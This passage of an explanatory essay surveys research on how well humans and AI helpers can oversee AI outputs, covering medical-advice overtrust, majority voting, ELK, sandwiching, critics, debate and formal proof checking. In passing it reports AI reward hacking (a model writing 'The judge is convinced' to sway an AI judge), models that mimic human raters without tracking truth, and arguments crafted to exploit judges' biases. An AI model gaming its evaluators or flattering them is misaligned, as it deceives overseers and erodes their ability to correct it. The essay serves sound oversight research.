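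Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, tested how well ordinary people judge medical answers. According to their preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), the researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer each one too. Four practising physicians marked each AI answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no". On their combined marks, 56 percent of the answers had high accuracy and 44 percent had low.

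The study recruited 300 people for three experiments. In the first two, each participant read ten questions with answers. The answers came from a pool of 30 written by doctors, 30 accurate ones written by the AI and 30 inaccurate ones written by the AI. Participants in the first experiment guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right 50 to 53 percent of the time. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

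In the second experiment, participants didn't know who had written the answers. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers as about equal to the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful.

The doctors' answers are a poor basis for comparison because they were quick forum posts, some with misspellings, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. "Low accuracy" also included answers that the physicians had mostly marked "maybe", so not all of them were dangerous. The model is old, and its error rate is weak evidence about current ones. But readers' difficulty judging the answers doesn't depend on the model. If clear writing earns good ratings even when the content is wrong, a reward model fitted to those ratings will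 learn more about clarity than about accuracy.

### When more raters make the verdict worse

Developers often collect several verdicts on an output and take the majority. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this helps. Suppose each rater has the same chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A larger panel is more likely to be right if that chance is above one half, and less likely if it is below:

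| Raters on the panel | Majority right, if each is right 45% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With 101 raters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = sum over k from 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(101 − k) ≈ 0.16

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. On average about 45 raters are right, with a standard deviation of 5, so a correct majority of at least 51 is more than one standard deviation above the average.

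Someone who guesses between two options is right half the time, so a rater who scores 45 percent must have some reason to prefer the wrong answer, such as a common misconception or a reassuring tone. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators who had three minutes per answer were right only 41.5 percent of the time when they judged answers from a model trained with RLHF.

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on hard cases falls. Suppose raters are right 85 percent of the time on 80 easy cases and 45 percent of the time on 20 hard ones, an average of 77 percent. A majority vote of 101 independent raters gets nearly all the easy cases right and 16 percent of the hard ones, so overall accuracy rises to about 83 percent. A developer would see the average improve, although the panel gets about 17 of the 20 hard cases wrong, compared with 11 for a single rater.

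Real raters also share many mistakes, which limits the gain from a larger panel. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of AI judges. The best panel of three scored 89.61 percent, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges mostly erred on the same cases. Voting can still help where people are usually right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the facts in answers from Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6 percent of the time.

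### Experts who can each rule something out

Some tasks need deep knowledge of more fields than anyone has mastered. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes asking experts only which options they can exclude. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still know that the heart is not the cause. Ruling out an option gives much less information than a full answer, since excluding one of ten possible diagnoses leaves nine.

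Expert review works better for finding harm than for establishing its absence. One expert who spots a danger may be enough to reject an answer, but calling it harmless requires checking every field where a danger might lie. A neurologist and a pharmacist could both approve a careful plan for reducing epilepsy tablets without considering that the user drives a lorry for a living.

### ARC's attempts to improve the labels

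Christiano and colleagues asked to what extent better labels could solve the problem, even for facts that no human knows. A human simulator reports only what people would conclude, and they wanted labels that it would get wrong. They considered three ways to improve the labels and found a counterexample to each.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first proposes having the person who made a plan label it. Someone operates the SmartVault by hand and tries to fool the people watching. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator knows what happened and labels it correctly, so training now penalizes a model that predicts the observer's verdict. A developer could do the same with medical advice by having neurologists write answers with a hidden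 error and label them dangerous.

But a model could match all these labels by reasoning as a very thorough person would, checking all 100 weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that this model would miss. The attack relies on physics that no human understands and corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent.

The next idea was for AI assistants to help people form hypotheses and run experiments, so that human understanding kept up with the AI's. The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy, but Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that researchers can solve this by having AIs debate each other or by dividing problems into parts small enough for a person to check.

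In ARC's counterexample, training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions improve, and the result need not be anything a scientist could explain. A future AI might learn to predict how proteins fold with far less computation than another would need to learn to explain why they fold that way. ARC wants a method that adds little to the computation needed for training, which limits how much science the assistants can do. A model could therefore learn to report what the best science possible within that limit would conclude. It would match every label but miss anything that science had not discovered.

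The last proposal would skip the science and use a search to find the change to people's picture of the world that lets them predict events best. People would then use the new picture to label cases. But the picture that predicts best may not contain any familiar objects. A simulation that follows every particle in the vault could predict the video perfectly without representing anything as a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict what the camera would show, but might not be able to tell whether the diamond was still there.

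Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our whole world. Writing such code might take us tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it correspond to everyday things might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once found. The researchers were not satisfied with this hope, since they could not describe how people would recognise the right match in every case. Searching for the match with labelled examples brings back the original problem, because the search may find a human simulator instead.

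Harm is harder to find in such a simulation than a diamond is. A diamond is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, so one can at least imagine a program that searches for it. To tell whether someone is worse off, a program would have to identify people and seizures, and then work out what each person cares about and what would have happened otherwise.

Better labels can prevent a great deal of harm even if they don't meet ARC's standard. Measuring how much AI help improves human verdicts in practice requires experiments.

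### Laypeople with a chatbot's help

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to run such experiments, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than laypeople but worse than experts. The laypeople try to supervise the model with some form of help, and the researchers compare the outcome with what experts achieve. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the remaining gap as the measure of how well the help works. The method needs experts who know the right answer, so it can't directly test supervision of tasks beyond present human knowledge.

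Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered difficult questions substantially better than either the model alone or unassisted people.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. They suggested a less encouraging explanation for some of the gain, which is that participants may have answered when they knew and otherwise accepted what the model said. Suppose a person knows 30 percent of the answers and guesses between two options on the rest, scoring 65 percent, while the model scores 75 percent both on the questions the person knows and on the others.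 Together they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5 percent, although the person has never detected a mistake by examining the model's reasoning. The pair's advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a test in which this strategy would not help much. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They averaged about 55 percent before talking to it and 71 percent afterwards, below the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting its original answers.

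Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They deferred to it less and did better on the questions it had got wrong, but were not significantly more accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues also examined 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the participant's answer was right. In 40, the participants exposed contradictions or pieced together the information themselves. In another 20, the model changed to the right answer during the conversation.

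In a second study, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues (2026) caution that they tested only simple forms of help, and that their results are little evidence of how well better forms might work.

### Evidence helps more than verdicts

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that judged 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly, well above the human raters' accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right about 60 percent of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71 percent of the time. The researchers therefore gave those 280 sentences to people and let the AI decide the rest.

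They also showed raters different parts of the AI's work. Raters who saw its search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, improved from 71.3 to 79.3 percent accuracy on the sentences it had judged correctly and did no worse on those it had judged wrongly. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled raters when it was wrong. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who saw only the evidence gave 91.3 percent accuracy, better than the AI alone.

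In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. The study also treated careful human raters' answers as correct, so it could not detect errors that those raters had missed too.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar danger on a wider range of tasks, such as recognising an AI's lies or unsafe plans. They collected verdicts from 416 people on 3,957 cases, with three raters voting on each. Some raters had no help, some saw three possible answers with reasons, and some worked with an AI that divided the task into parts and filled in many of them.

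| Accuracy of the vote | No help | Three possible answers | Task divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Cases the AI got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Raters with help corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to involve raters. Even when the three answers included the correct one, they seldom chose it if the AI's top choice was wrong. A developer who looked only at the first row would miss this and might conclude that dividing the task had helped a little. The study can't establish that the help caused these differences, because its design didn't isolate the effect of the help.

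In 12.7 percent of cases, people without help were right and Claude Sonnet, the AI used for comparison, was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for the AI alone. But none of the rules Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between them reliably captured this advantage.

Critics, models trained to find faults in another model's work, have a similar record. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI's critics found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", but they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so human judgement mainly helped by removing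 false alarms.

### What happens when two AIs argue

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Supporters of this method hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge could reach the right verdict even when they couldn't find the answer alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who talked to a single AI that argued for an assigned answer. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the 9-point difference in final accuracy could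 be chance in groups of this size.

Voting gave better results. Groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. This fits Condorcet's calculation that a majority vote helps only if voters are more often right than wrong. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further. Most AI judges gained little from debates, and some did worse.

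A debate can also reward skill at arguing. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit common biases, sometimes choosing the side that accused the real culprit and sometimes the other. This shifted verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading.

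People were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the difference may partly reflect which stories were harder. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. They may have been better judges anyway, but the result agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence helps more than opinions.

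*When does debate help a weak judge?* advises using debate only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks criticisms instead of taking the critic's word for them. A layperson can check whether a quotation appears in a source, but has to take the critic's word that a drug is dangerous if the evidence is a statistical argument they can't follow.

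Opponents can also help in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that faced no opponent learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Adding an opponent and then a rebuttal largely compensated for deliberately weakening the AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight. Debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

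### Mathematics has a checker

AI systems now produce mathematics that very few people can judge. Liu and colleagues mention OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field. But a verdict on a proof need not depend on anyone understanding it. A mathematician or an AI can write the proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a small program then checks each step. The result is the same even if the proof is too long for anyone to read or was written by an AI that tends to flatter people.

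People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is usually much easier than following the proof. Because software checks the proof itself, experts are left with a task they can manage, even when none of them could follow the proof in the time allowed. In 2026, machine-checked proofs have settled results that few people understand.

Someone can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted rules for 2027 in response to authors who don't understand their own papers. A checker can verify such an author's theorem, but the author can't explain the idea behind it.

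Harm has no comparable checker. To build one, someone would first have to supply the standard of welfare and the baseline that definitions of harm leave open. Even a perfect definition would not be enough, because whether someone has a seizure depends on their body and on what they do after reading the reply, which can't be derived from axioms. Incomplete automatic checks may also accept outputs that don't do what the developer intended, as Liu and colleagues note.

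### The parts of harm that people can measure

Some parts of harm do allow a test that doesn't rely on a rater's opinion:

| What to measure | How | What the measurement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Compare death rates with and without the advice | Injuries, distress and anything else short of death |
| Working exploits, meaning code that breaks into a system through a security flaw | Run the code against an isolated copy of the system | Whether anyone would use it, and for what |
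| Financial losses | Compare people's accounts with those of a similar group | How much the money mattered to those who lost it |

The test for exploits comes closest to a proof checker. It gives a clear result within minutes, before anyone is harmed, and works even if no reviewer understands the code. But it measures a dangerous ability rather than harm. A company may want a working exploit to show that its own system needs repair. Code that fails the test isn't necessarily harmless either, since it might work against a different version of the system.

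Deaths and losses are closer to harm itself, but people can count them only after they happen. Training a model only on such measurements would also give it no reason to avoid the harms in the last column. For example, a chatbot could make its users miserable while keeping them alive and solvent.

Still, counting cases can reveal a harm even when nobody understands how it happens. The studies available in 1970 linked infant deaths to babies sleeping on their fronts, and parents could have acted on that link without knowing how the position caused deaths. But someone has to know what to count. In 1973 nobody had a reason to look for extra skin cancers from spray cans, and a search would probably have found none, because most of the damage to the ozone layer was still to come.
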